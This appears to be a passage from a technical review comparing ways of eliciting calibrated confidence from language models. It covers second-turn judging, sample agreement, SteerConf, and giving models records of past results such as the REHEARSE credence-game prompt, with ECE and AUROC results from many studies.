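The fairest test of these predictions is a study that tries both approaches on the same model and questions. Kim and Kang showed that differences in the measuring prompt can otherwise reverse the result.

### One reply or a second turn

Tian and colleagues ran the simplest comparison. They asked GPT-3.5 to state its confidence as a number, either along with the answer or in a second turn. They also estimated P(True), the probability that the model judges its answer to be true, by sampling its verdicts. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each method.

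| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number given with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number given in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| P(True) from sampled verdicts | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Vote frequency, ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |

The confidence number given with the answer did best on all three datasets. Asking for it in a second turn nearly doubled ECE on TriviaQA, even though the model had a finished answer to judge. This fits the later finding by Sanz-Guerrero's group that models are more confident in an answer that appears in their own turn. Each prompt also produced its own answers, so differences in accuracy could account for part of the gap.

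P(True) was also harder to correct with labelled data. On SciQ, temperature scaling reduced the plain number's ECE from 0.234 to 0.084, but P(True)'s only from 0.312 to 0.309. Scaling can't change a confidence of exactly 0 or 1, so GPT-3.5 probably gave the same verdict nearly every time.

The second turn did less harm when the model had listed several answers. With two guesses, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.047 using two turns and 0.050 using one, but one turn still did better on SciQ and TruthfulQA.

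None of these prompts asked for reasoning, so they test the effect of when the model gives its confidence, not whether reasoning first is better than judging afterwards. Xiong and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly, using five prompts on five datasets. No prompt was best in every case, but self-probing was the most consistent on GPT-4 and Top-K did best on GPT-3.5. Self-probing may have done better than Tian's bare second turn because it used a new chat and included a short analysis. The choice of prompt affected ECE much more than AUROC, which stayed close to chance on average.

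### Similar averages from different effects

Fang and colleagues tested both approaches on four models and three datasets, with 500 questions per dataset in each of five runs. Average ECE was 0.311 for the plain request, 0.218 for self-assessment and 0.221 for Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model list facts before it reasons. The last two averages are close, but the two methods helped different models.

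The next table averages their results separately for two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and two that reason by default, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC. (The vote-frequency row is the method Fang's group calls "Top-K", which takes five separate samples and is not the Top-K prompt.)

| Method | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.46, 0.49, 0.56 | 0.81, 0.13, 0.72 |
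| Self-assessment | 0.46, 0.32, 0.59 | 0.81, 0.12, 0.75 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 0.59, 0.29, 0.64 | 0.81, 0.15, 0.73 |
| Chain of thought | 0.74, 0.19, 0.66 | 0.82, 0.14, 0.72 |
| Vote frequency, five samples | 0.42, 0.45, 0.61 | 0.79, 0.14, 0.74 |

Reasoning first was better on every measure for the ordinary models, and a plain chain of thought beat the more elaborate Fact-and-Reflection. Self-assessment was slightly better for the reasoning models, mostly in ranking. On MMLU-Pro, it raised AUROC from 0.700 to 0.788 for o3-mini and from 0.728 to 0.788 for gpt-oss-20B.

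More than half of self-assessment's average improvement in ECE comes from one of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, Llama on GSM8K. ECE fell from 0.833 to 0.220 for that combination, while accuracy stayed at about 13% and AUROC reached only 0.568. The model's average confidence must have dropped from about 96% to 35% or less, but the drop had little to do with which answers were right. Self-assessment's Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.11 that would have resulted from giving every answer a confidence of 12.7%.

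On TriviaQA, where Llama got more than 70% of the answers right, self-assessment worsened ECE from 0.199 to 0.237 and AUROC from 0.650 to 0.613. Fact-and-Reflection improved ECE to 0.089 and AUROC to 0.750, with no change in accuracy. This is the clearest case in Fang's results of a reasoning prompt improving the confidence itself.

On GSM8K, Fact-and-Reflection raised Llama's accuracy from 12.8% to 45.8% and lowered its ECE from 0.833 to 0.402, so about three quarters of the drop in ECE came from getting more questions right. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right without becoming less confident.

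Yang's group proposes two ways to remove this effect when comparing models, and either would also work for comparing prompts. The first scores only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second reweights the answers until the accuracies match. To lower Fact-and-Reflection's accuracy on GSM8K from 45.8% to self-assessment's 12.7%, each right answer would count 0.127/0.458, or about 0.28, and each wrong one 0.873/0.542, or about 1.61. Llama's average confidence with Fact-and-Reflection was about 86%, so if it was equally confident in right and wrong answers, its ECE after reweighting would be about 0.73. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because right answers tended to get higher confidence (AUROC 0.626), but still far above self-assessment's 0.220.

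Self-assessment did more to reduce Llama's overconfidence on these problems, but 87 of every 100 answers were still wrong, so it is of little use to someone who needs the answers. A user would do better to let the model show its working first and then address any remaining overconfidence.

### Results on newer models

Meyer and colleagues compared four signals on their 99 trivia questions. Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC.

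| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number given with the answer | 0.029, 0.956 | 0.048, 0.937 |
| P(True) in a second call | 0.133, 0.920 | 0.075, 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.064, 0.765 | 0.144, 0.790 |
| Average of the first number and agreement | 0.032, 0.973 | 0.075, 0.926 |

As with GPT-3.5, the confidence given with the answer was the best calibrated. P(True) made DeepSeek underconfident but ranked Sonnet's answers slightly better. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so a few answers could change the ranking results. Sonnet's 8 wrong and 91 right answers form 728 wrong-right pairs, and the difference between 0.937 and 0.959 amounts to about 16 of them. A single wrong answer moving past 16 right ones could produce this difference.

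A second call can also ask for criticism. Mei and colleagues gave the model its reasoning from the first session in a new session and asked for a new confidence in the original answer. A neutral prompt slightly raised average ECE across three reasoning models. Two prompts that told the model to look for flaws lowered it, with the largest drop on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

The effect varied by model, which the averages don't show. The second call improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled. Mei's group has no real explanation for this. They also didn't measure AUROC, so the improvements in the other two models could be a general drop in confidence because the models were told to find fault.

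*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model. In three versions, the model reasoned, answered and gave its confidence in a single reply. In three others, a separate pass read the full reasoning and judged the answer. The best single-reply version had an average AUROC of 0.732 in mathematics, 0.772 in science and 0.714 in the humanities, compared with 0.738, 0.764 and 0.718 for the best judging version. For models that already reason at length, the two approaches performed almost equally well, but judging required an extra pass.

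A judge told to look for hedging and other signs of certainty did worst of the six. This agrees with Yoon's experiment, in which deleting the hedges from a model's reasoning improved AUROC.

### When repeated samples help

Vote frequency, the share of repeated answers that agree, is an alternative to both approaches because it also needs no training and works through an ordinary text interface. It did very well in a 2023 test by Xiong's group, who had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times with chain of thought and compared vote frequency with the confidence the model stated in a single reply.

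| Dataset | AUROC, stated once | AUROC, agreement of five |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| Business ethics | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| Dates | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| Law | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| StrategyQA | 0.598 | 0.608 |

In Meyer's experiment, agreement was the weakest signal for both models. The kind of question explains much of the difference. A model can go wrong at many points in a word problem, and each mistake tends to give a different number. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over ten numbers, two wrong attempts would agree only a tenth of the time. On a yes-or-no question like those in StrategyQA, two wrong attempts always agree. On a trivia question, the model often has one wrong name in memory and repeats it.

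Unanimous mistakes put a ceiling on AUROC. DeepSeek had four among its nine wrong answers, and a right answer can at best tie with those. The highest AUROC that agreement could have reached is therefore

$$\frac{5}{9}+\frac{4}{9}\times\frac12\approx 0.78,$$

and it reached 0.765. For Sonnet, with two unanimous mistakes out of eight, the ceiling was 0.875 and the result 0.790, so its samples must also have disagreed with some right answers. Some of that could be wording, because a program matched the answers as text.

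Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same problem on harder questions. Fifty-three people in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, where each question has four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of the results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate on the same questions, but its samples agreed less often, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Agreement was more closely related to correctness on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.52 on competition mathematics and 0.35 on GPQA.

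Ding also compared three signals from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. ECE was 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for P(True), but 50 questions are too few to show clearly which is best. Averaging the three signals' ranks lowered ECE to 0.13, but the combined score ranked the answers no better than agreement alone. Ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, which is close to the model's accuracy on GPQA, so the low ECE may be a coincidence.

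Even on GSM8K, agreement is no longer as strong a signal as it was for GPT-3.5. In Del's reasoning models, eight samples gave an average AUROC of only 0.707 on that dataset. These models solve most of the problems, and the mistakes that remain are probably ones they tend to repeat. What helped more was using agreement together with stated confidence. Del and colleagues average the two:

$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\,(\text{share of samples that agree})+\tfrac12\,(\text{their average stated confidence}).$$

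Suppose a model answers "potassium" to the Humphry Davy question twice, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. The score is $(1+0.85)/2\approx0.93$. If the second reply is "sodium" instead, and a coin toss selects "potassium", which had a confidence of 0.9, the score is $(0.5+0.9)/2=0.7$. The table shows AUROC averaged over three models.

| Signal | Mathematics | Science and technical subjects | Humanities |
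|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, two samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence ranked answers better with two samples than either signal did alone with eight. Two samples can only agree or disagree, and stated confidence then orders the answers within each group. The exact weights made little difference as long as both signals counted. Del's group measured only ranking, so a score of 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance of being right.

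In Meyer's experiment, the same kind of average gave no reliable improvement. The plain number already had an AUROC above 0.93, which left little to gain, and with only nine errors, the experiment couldn't have detected a small benefit.

Samples can also contain ranked lists. Xiong's group asked GPT-4 for its top guesses several times and used only their order. They fitted probabilities to the rankings so that answer $u$ comes before answer $v$ with probability $P(u)/(P(u)+P(v))$. If only potassium and sodium appear, and potassium comes first in four lists out of five, potassium's probability is 0.8. This method's average ECE over six datasets was 0.069, compared with 0.120 for simple agreement, but its AUROC was almost the same (0.676 versus 0.669). Weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave the best AUROC on five of the six datasets, but on GSM8K its AUROC fell to 0.410, worse than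 guessing.

### Combining cautious and confident prompts

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses five prompts, ranging from very cautious to very confident, instead of repeating one. The middle prompt is a plain request. As worded in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), the mildly cautious prompt warns the model against high confidence in a wrong answer, and the mildly confident one warns against low confidence in a right answer. The two extreme prompts also tell the model to give almost everything low or high confidence, respectively.

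The method then combines the five replies. If $\mu$ is the average of the stated confidences, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $\kappa$ the share of replies with the most common answer, the final confidence is

$$c=\mu\cdot\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}.$$

Suppose the five confidences are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers agree. Then $\mu=0.8$, $\kappa=0.8$ and the last factor is about 0.82, so $c\approx0.52$. The idea is that if a model has learned the answer, its confidence will stay steady whatever the instruction. The value of $c$ also determines which of the five replies is used as the final answer, so the method can change accuracy too.

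None of the factors can exceed 1, so the result is never above the average stated confidence. That helps an overconfident model and can hurt any other. The formula also lowers the confidence when the model follows the instructions to sound cautious or sure. In the example, the final confidence would be only 0.65 even if all five answers agreed. This may be why Miao and Ungar found that SteerConf greatly increased ECE for one Llama model.

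Zhou's group compared it with other methods on five datasets. For GPT-3.5, the scores for the other methods are identical to those Xiong's group had published, so the comparison mixes two experiments. The difference matters because Zhou's own chain-of-thought run on GSM8K had an ECE of 0.203, twice the published 0.101. The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 are a better guide to how the methods compare.

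| Method on Llama 3 | Calls | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 0.122 | 0.565 |
| Top-K with five guesses | 1 | 0.186 | 0.541 |
| Agreement of five repeats | 5 | 0.139 | 0.652 |
| Agreement after misleading hints | 5 | 0.135 | 0.703 |
| SteerConf | 5 | 0.075 | 0.745 |

The ECE figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives SteerConf's ECE for Llama 3 on law questions as 0.033 in one place and 0.209 in another. The AUROC figures are consistent, and SteerConf has the best average AUROC for the same number of calls.

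It isn't clear whether SteerConf's better results come from its cautious and confident instructions. SteerConf uses both agreement and stated confidence, while the two sampling methods in the table use only agreement. Del's results show that adding stated confidence to agreement can raise AUROC a lot without these instructions. A fair test would use SteerConf's formula to combine five repeats without the instructions, but Zhou's comparison doesn't include one.

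### Calls and choice of method

The plain request, chain of thought and the Top-K prompt each take one model call. Fact-and-Reflection takes one or more, depending on whether its steps share a prompt. Self-probing, a second-turn request and P(True) with token probabilities each take two. A user who has to estimate P(True) from ten sampled verdicts needs eleven. Vote frequency takes one call per sample, and SteerConf takes five. DINCO, which rates rival answers separately, takes at least twelve with five rivals and five samples.

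Calls also differ in length. If an answer with reasoning takes 4,000 tokens and a bare verdict takes 10, five samples take 20,000 tokens, while one answer and a verdict take 4,010. Most of that saving disappears if the judge is a reasoning model that writes another long chain of thought. A second sample then takes about as many tokens as a verdict, and Del's results favor the second sample.

The table lists the method with the best support for each kind of task and model.

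| Task | Model type | Method | Calls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Strong recent models | Number given with the answer | 1 | Meyer and colleagues; eight or nine errors per model |
| Trivia | Small ordinary model | Fact-and-Reflection | 1 or more | Fang and colleagues; Llama-3.1-8B only |
| Difficult factual questions | Reasoning models | Second call that asks for flaws | 2 | Mei and colleagues; harmful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
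| Academic multiple choice | Ordinary models | Chain of thought or Fact-and-Reflection | 1 or more | Fang and colleagues |
| Word problems | Ordinary models | Chain of thought with vote frequency | 5 | Xiong and colleagues; GPT-3.5 |
| Mathematics and academic questions | Open reasoning models | Agreement averaged with stated confidence | 2 | Del and colleagues; ranking only |

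## What one question cannot show, and what a record of past results adds

None of the methods recommended above gives the model a record of how accurate its earlier confidence estimates were. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to many answers, and only 70% of them are right. Reasoning for longer, listing rival answers or reviewing each answer in a second call would not provide the model with that 70% figure.

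### The argument from a single question

The argument has three premises:

1. Calibration is a property of many answers, as Andrew Critch also stresses in *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, an overview of a game for training people.
2. The prompt for one question contains no outcomes, either for this answer or for earlier ones.
3. A model's text on one question can be the same whether its 90% answers are usually right or often wrong.

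A model therefore can't detect a steady bias in its confidence from a single question. The right correction depends on what share of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Nothing in the model's input changes with that share, so it states the same confidence whether the share is 90% or 70%.

Outcomes settle the matter fairly quickly. A wrong answer is three times as likely from a model that is right 70% of the time as from one that is right 90% of the time, while a right answer is only 7/9 as likely. After $w$ wrong answers and $r$ right ones, the evidence favors the 70% model by a factor of

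$$3^{w}\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^{r}.$$

Three wrong answers out of 10 give a factor of about 4.6, which is only suggestive, while 15 wrong out of 50 give a factor of over 2,000.

### What training may already have taught the model

The model also has information from its training, where it saw a vast number of questions with their answers and may have learned how often it gets each kind right. Nakkiran's results support this, since base models were well calibrated without any record in the prompt. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state better-calibrated confidence and examined its activations before and after. It concluded that the signal was already present in the pretrained model, and that training mainly changed how the model put it into words.

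This reply weakens the conclusion but doesn't overturn it. One question can't reveal a bias the model hasn't already learned about, and there are good reasons to expect such biases. Post-training changes both the answers and the stated confidence, often without rewarding calibration. Users also ask kinds of questions on which the model has never seen its own results. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe themselves consistently, notes that calibration is unusual among self-descriptions. A model can't compute its own accuracy and has to get it from an external source of truth.

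If models had a private sense of their own error rates, they should predict their own results better than other models can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which MMLU questions each model would answer correctly. When the predictor saw only the question, Llama had no advantage in predicting its own results: its accuracy was 77.6%, and Qwen's accuracy in predicting Llama's results was 78.2%. When the predictor could also see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results more accurately, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself. Exposure to a model's past results improved the predictions, whichever model made them.

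### Why an instruction to be cautious is not a correction

A user who has heard that language models are overconfident might add "Be cautious and don't overstate your confidence" to every prompt. Suppose this lowers every stated 90% to 70%. The Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21 if the model is right 70% of the time, but worsens from 0.09 to 0.13 if it is right 90% of the time. The user needs a record of past results to know which case applies.

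Knowing the average bias isn't enough either, because the bias varies with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, a gap of 9 points, but it also reports that the models lowered their confidence too little as tasks got harder. As an invented example with the same averages, suppose half the tasks are easy, with 92% confidence and 93% accuracy, and half are hard, with 84% confidence and 65% accuracy. ECE is 10 points. Subtracting 9 points from every confidence brings the average bias to zero, but ECE is still 10 points because the model is now underconfident by 10 points on the easy tasks and overconfident by 10 on the hard ones.

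### Correcting the numbers with labelled answers

Temperature scaling uses outcomes directly, and it cut GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084. Tian and colleagues split the SciQ questions into five parts, fitted the temperature on one part and scored the other four, then repeated this for each part and averaged the results. Each fit therefore used about 200 questions with known answers, drawn from the same dataset as the questions being scored.

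The same procedure lowered ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.389 to 0.256, so one constant couldn't remove most of the error there. On TriviaQA, where the model was already fairly well calibrated, ECE rose slightly, from 0.068 to 0.076. A blanket instruction to be cautious could raise it much more. The fitted temperature depends on the results, so the correction is small when there is little bias in the labelled answers.

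Labelled answers from a different dataset are less useful. Xiao's group trained a model to predict correctness on MMLU and then used it on TriviaQA, where its ECE was 0.105. After they adjusted its output with 5% of the TriviaQA data, ECE fell to 0.031. AUROC stayed at 0.896, so the model already ranked answers well, and the TriviaQA results corrected how high or low its confidence was.

### From a game for people to a prompt

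Another option is to give the model the outcomes and let it make the correction. The idea comes from the credence game, which Critch built in 2012 with Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia for the Center for Applied Rationality. A player answers two-option questions and states a confidence from 50% to 99% in each answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer gains 85 points and a wrong one loses 232. A player who is right 70% of the time gains an average of 12 points per question by saying 70%, but loses an average of 10 by saying 90%.

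Critch expects practice to help because the questions change but the player's feeling of certainty doesn't. Someone who learns that their "almost certain" feeling is right 70% of the time can use that on a new subject. Critch hopes that this will work across subjects and invites social scientists to test it. Xiao's group makes a related comparison with human forecasters, who improve, though imperfectly, by writing down their predictions and looking for systematic errors. A language model normally has no such record of its past predictions.

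*Credence Calibration Game?* (Fang, Zhao and Cheng, 2025) turned the game into a prompt. Two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models played it, then answered new questions from MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA with the game history placed before them. This first version added no chain of thought, so it mostly isolates the effect of the record. With the heavier penalties for wrong answers, average ECE over the eight combinations of model and dataset fell from 0.433 to 0.348. Accuracy also fell by about a point, so the lower ECE came from the models becoming less confident rather than better at answering.

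The 2026 revision, REHEARSE, works as follows:

1. The model answers 50 four-option questions from TruthfulQA and gives a confidence for each.
2. After each answer, a program adds the correct answer, a score, the running accuracy and average confidence, and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident."
3. The program places the text of all 50 rounds before every new test question, with an instruction to study the feedback and adjust.
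4. The model reasons step by step, then gives its answer and a confidence between 10% and 99%.

The record is 1,500 to 3,000 tokens long. Together, the record and the reasoning make each answer take three to four times as much computation as the plain request.

For a question with $k$ options and a stated confidence of $c$, the score is

$$s(c)=\begin{cases}\log_2\dfrac{c}{1/k} & \text{if the answer is right,}\\[2ex] \log_2\dfrac{1-c}{1-1/k} & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

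A confidence of $1/k$, equivalent to guessing, scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The record shows this score multiplied by 30 and rounded. With four options and 90% confidence, a right answer scores $30\log_2 3.6\approx 55$ points and a wrong one $30\log_2(0.1/0.75)\approx -87$.

This rule is proper. If the model is right with probability $q$, the derivative of its expected score is

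$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathbb{E}[s(c)]=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{q}{c}-\frac{1-q}{1-c}\right)=\frac{q-c}{c(1-c)\ln 2}.$$

The derivative is positive below $q$ and negative above it, so the expected score is highest at $c=q$. A model that is right 70% of the time averages about 19 displayed points with a stated confidence of 70%, 13 with 90%, and −14 with 99%.

Apps for training people use similar rules. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) sets out rules for one of them, Calibrate Your Judgment, which shows users points after each prediction. According to *bitbets a simple scoring system for forecaster training*, the app's rule, designed by Spencer Greenberg, is a logarithmic score with a limit on confidence and a linear rescaling.

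### How much the record adds

REHEARSE combines the record with chain of thought, and Fang and colleagues tested each part separately on four models and three datasets. The estimate of average confidence is again accuracy plus ECE.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.946 | 0.641 |
| Record alone | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.905 | 0.658 |
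| Chain of thought alone | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.944 | 0.692 |
| Record and chain of thought | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.904 | 0.677 |

The full method lowers ECE by 0.181. Chain of thought alone accounts for 0.145 of that, or about four fifths, almost entirely by raising accuracy. The record of past results barely affects accuracy but lowers implied confidence by about 4 points, with or without chain of thought, which is a small change in the right direction. Adding the record to chain of thought also lowers AUROC slightly.

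The record matters more for models that already reason by default, because asking them for a chain of thought doesn't lower their ECE. The next table gives averages over the three datasets for the plain request, the record alone, and the full method, in that order.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.534, 0.474, 0.176 | 0.565, 0.606, 0.652 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.452, 0.412, 0.118 | 0.558, 0.651, 0.672 |
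| o3-mini | 0.101, 0.080, 0.087 | 0.720, 0.684, 0.684 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159, 0.149, 0.139 | 0.721, 0.692, 0.701 |

The record alone made the two reasoning models slightly better calibrated but slightly worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. For o3-mini on MMLU-Pro, ECE fell from 0.172 to 0.139 and AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.663. These differences are close to the variation between runs. AUROC rose for the two ordinary models, possibly because the confidence they stated without the record hardly varied, and the record contains examples of different confidence levels.

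Like a blanket instruction, the record can also worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. On GSM8K, the record alone raised gpt-oss-20B's ECE from 0.011 to 0.049. The model had probably become underconfident, because its accuracy with the record was 94.2%, and overconfidence could produce an error that large only if the model gave nearly every answer 99% or more. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, so a record of answers to it is likely to contain many warnings about overconfidence, even when the model is about to do arithmetic it is good at.

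If the models were estimating their bias from the record, a longer record should help. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 14 points with ten outcomes and about 6 with 50. Fang and colleagues tried games of 10, 25, 50 and 100 rounds with Llama and Gemma on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. Ten rounds gave the lowest ECE in three of the four combinations, and more rounds clearly helped only Gemma on GSM8K, where ECE fell from 0.055 with ten rounds to 0.014 with 50. Results varied less between runs with 50 rounds than with ten. This pattern is more consistent with the models using the record as a general hint than with their calculating their bias from it. None of the ablations replaces the record with a single sentence such as "You are usually overconfident," which would be the most useful comparison.

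### A rule that rewards exaggeration

Fang and colleagues compared the logarithmic rule with a linear one, which adds $c-1/k$ for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They describe this rule as strictly proper too, but it isn't. If the model is right with probability $q$, its expected score is

$$q\left(c-\tfrac1k\right)-(1-q)\left(c-\tfrac1k\right)=(2q-1)\left(c-\tfrac1k\right).$$

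This is linear in $c$, so it does not peak at $q$. A model that is right 65% of the time on four-option questions has an expected score of $0.3(c-0.25)$. That is 0.12 if it reports its true accuracy of 65% and 0.22 if it reports 99%, so it scores best by always reporting the maximum. A model that is right less than half the time scores best by reporting the minimum. Critch's overview describes the same problem with a symmetric linear rule, under which the best strategy is always to say 99%.

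The 2025 version also had this problem. Its symmetric game gave 85 points for a right answer given at 90% confidence and took away 85 for a wrong one. The instructions advised the model to report its confidence honestly, although exaggerating would have earned more points.

The choice of rule made little difference to the results:

| Model and questions | ECE, logarithmic rule | ECE, linear rule |
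|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 0.329 | 0.356 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.106 | 0.108 |
| Gemma-3-27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.264 | 0.281 |
| Gemma-3-27B, GSM8K | 0.014 | 0.016 |

A model that had learned to maximize its score under the linear rule would report 99% confidence on GSM8K, where Llama was right 82% of the time. Llama's implied average confidence was about 93% under both rules, so the incentive seems to have had little influence. A proper rule guarantees honesty only from someone who maximizes their expected score, and a model reading a finished record cannot earn more points. Both versions of the record contain the same kind of marks, accuracy figures and verdicts, and these more likely explain the change in confidence.

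The scoring rule might matter more in training, where rewards change the model. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model to predict whether it would finish multi-step shopping tasks. Six different confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, compared with 0.559 for training without one. One of the six was an improper rule with the same straight-line expected score as Fang's, but AUROC can't show whether it left the confidence levels too extreme.

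### The game's answers are labels

REHEARSE needs the correct answers to 50 questions, which its program uses to score the game and prints in the record. Fang and colleagues nevertheless present the method as unsupervised, and they left temperature scaling out of their comparison because it needs a labelled set. REHEARSE doesn't need labels for the user's own questions, which is convenient because anyone can download TruthfulQA, but a simple arithmetic correction could use the same 50 results.

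In the example record for Llama, accuracy is 65% and average confidence is 83%, a gap of 18 points. The table estimates the effect of having a program subtract those 18 points from Llama's ordinary chain-of-thought confidence. All values are percentages or percentage points, and the confidence figures are the earlier estimates, made by adding ECE to accuracy.

| Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | After subtracting 18 | Remaining gap | REHEARSE's ECE |
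|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.2 | 89.8 | 71.8 | −2.4 | 9.3 |
| GSM8K | 85.1 | 98.4 | 80.4 | −4.7 | 10.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.2 | 83.5 | 65.5 | +22.3 | 32.9 |

The remaining gap is an average, so ECE could be considerably larger. The estimate also relies on one example record. Still, subtraction works well enough here to be a baseline that REHEARSE should have to beat. With the record in its prompt, Llama lowered its confidence by only 5 to 7 points on each dataset, about a third of the gap shown in the record.

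The MMLU-Pro row also shows that a correction learned on one set of questions can be wrong for others. Llama was overconfident by 18 points in the example game but by about 40 on MMLU-Pro, and neither the model nor a program could have predicted the larger gap from the game's results.

### Other ways to give a model its results

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying \$1 for success and charging \$1 for failure. The model had an even chance of being able to solve each task, so always accepting or always declining would earn nothing on average. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model estimated its chance of success. Its earlier decisions, attempts and results all stayed in the prompt, but it learned the outcomes only of contracts it had accepted.

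Every model remained overconfident, with an average estimate above 50% even on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly moved. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat but became much more selective, accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they gained experience. AUROC improved only slightly for most models, so the extra profit came mainly from accepting fewer contracts rather than from picking better ones. Failures changed these models' decisions more than their stated confidence, so stated confidence alone would not have shown most of the learning.

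Worked examples in the prompt are a weaker form of feedback because they usually contain right answers but not the model's own mistakes. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the token probabilities of early Llama models. On film reviews, the 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.083 with no examples, 0.163 with one and 0.080 with eight, although accuracy rose throughout. Examples don't reliably improve written confidence in newer models either. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), three examples slightly improved the Brier scores of Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on GSM8K but worsened all three on TriviaQA. Three examples would be too few to reveal a bias even if they included the model's own results.

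A record may be more useful if it covers questions like the current one. Xiao and colleagues collected a model's past answers and marked each as right or wrong. For each new answer, they found the five most similar answers in the collection and put them in the prompt of a judge, which estimated whether the new answer was correct. The table lists ECE and then AUROC on MMLU.

| Judge and model being judged | Without past results | With five past results |
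|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B judging Gemma3-27B | 0.166, 0.725 | 0.119, 0.796 |
| Qwen3-32B judging Llama3.1-8B | 0.161, 0.833 | 0.103, 0.862 |
| Qwen3-8B judging Gemma3-27B | 0.160, 0.738 | 0.155, 0.726 |
| Qwen3-8B judging Llama3.1-8B | 0.160, 0.805 | 0.166, 0.785 |

Similar past answers can indicate which subjects are difficult for the model, whereas REHEARSE can't because it puts the same 50 rounds before every question. Both calibration and ranking improved for the larger judge, but the smaller judge did not clearly benefit. The search for similar answers drew on roughly 10,000 marked answers, far more than temperature scaling needs.

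*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents, which take actions such as clicking a link or running a command. Before each action, a critic model estimates the chance that it will advance the task. After the task ends, a language model marks each action as productive or unproductive. The program stores these marks with the critic's original confidence, and for each new action it retrieves similar past actions, both productive and unproductive. The next table shows ECE and AUROC with GPT-5.4 as the critic.

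| Type of task | Confidence stated without records | With retrieved records |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded web browsing | 0.500, 0.502 | 0.176, 0.704 |
| Live web browsing | 0.528, 0.480 | 0.171, 0.764 |
| Mobile apps | 0.216, 0.762 | 0.183, 0.776 |
| Shell commands | 0.338, 0.590 | 0.254, 0.635 |

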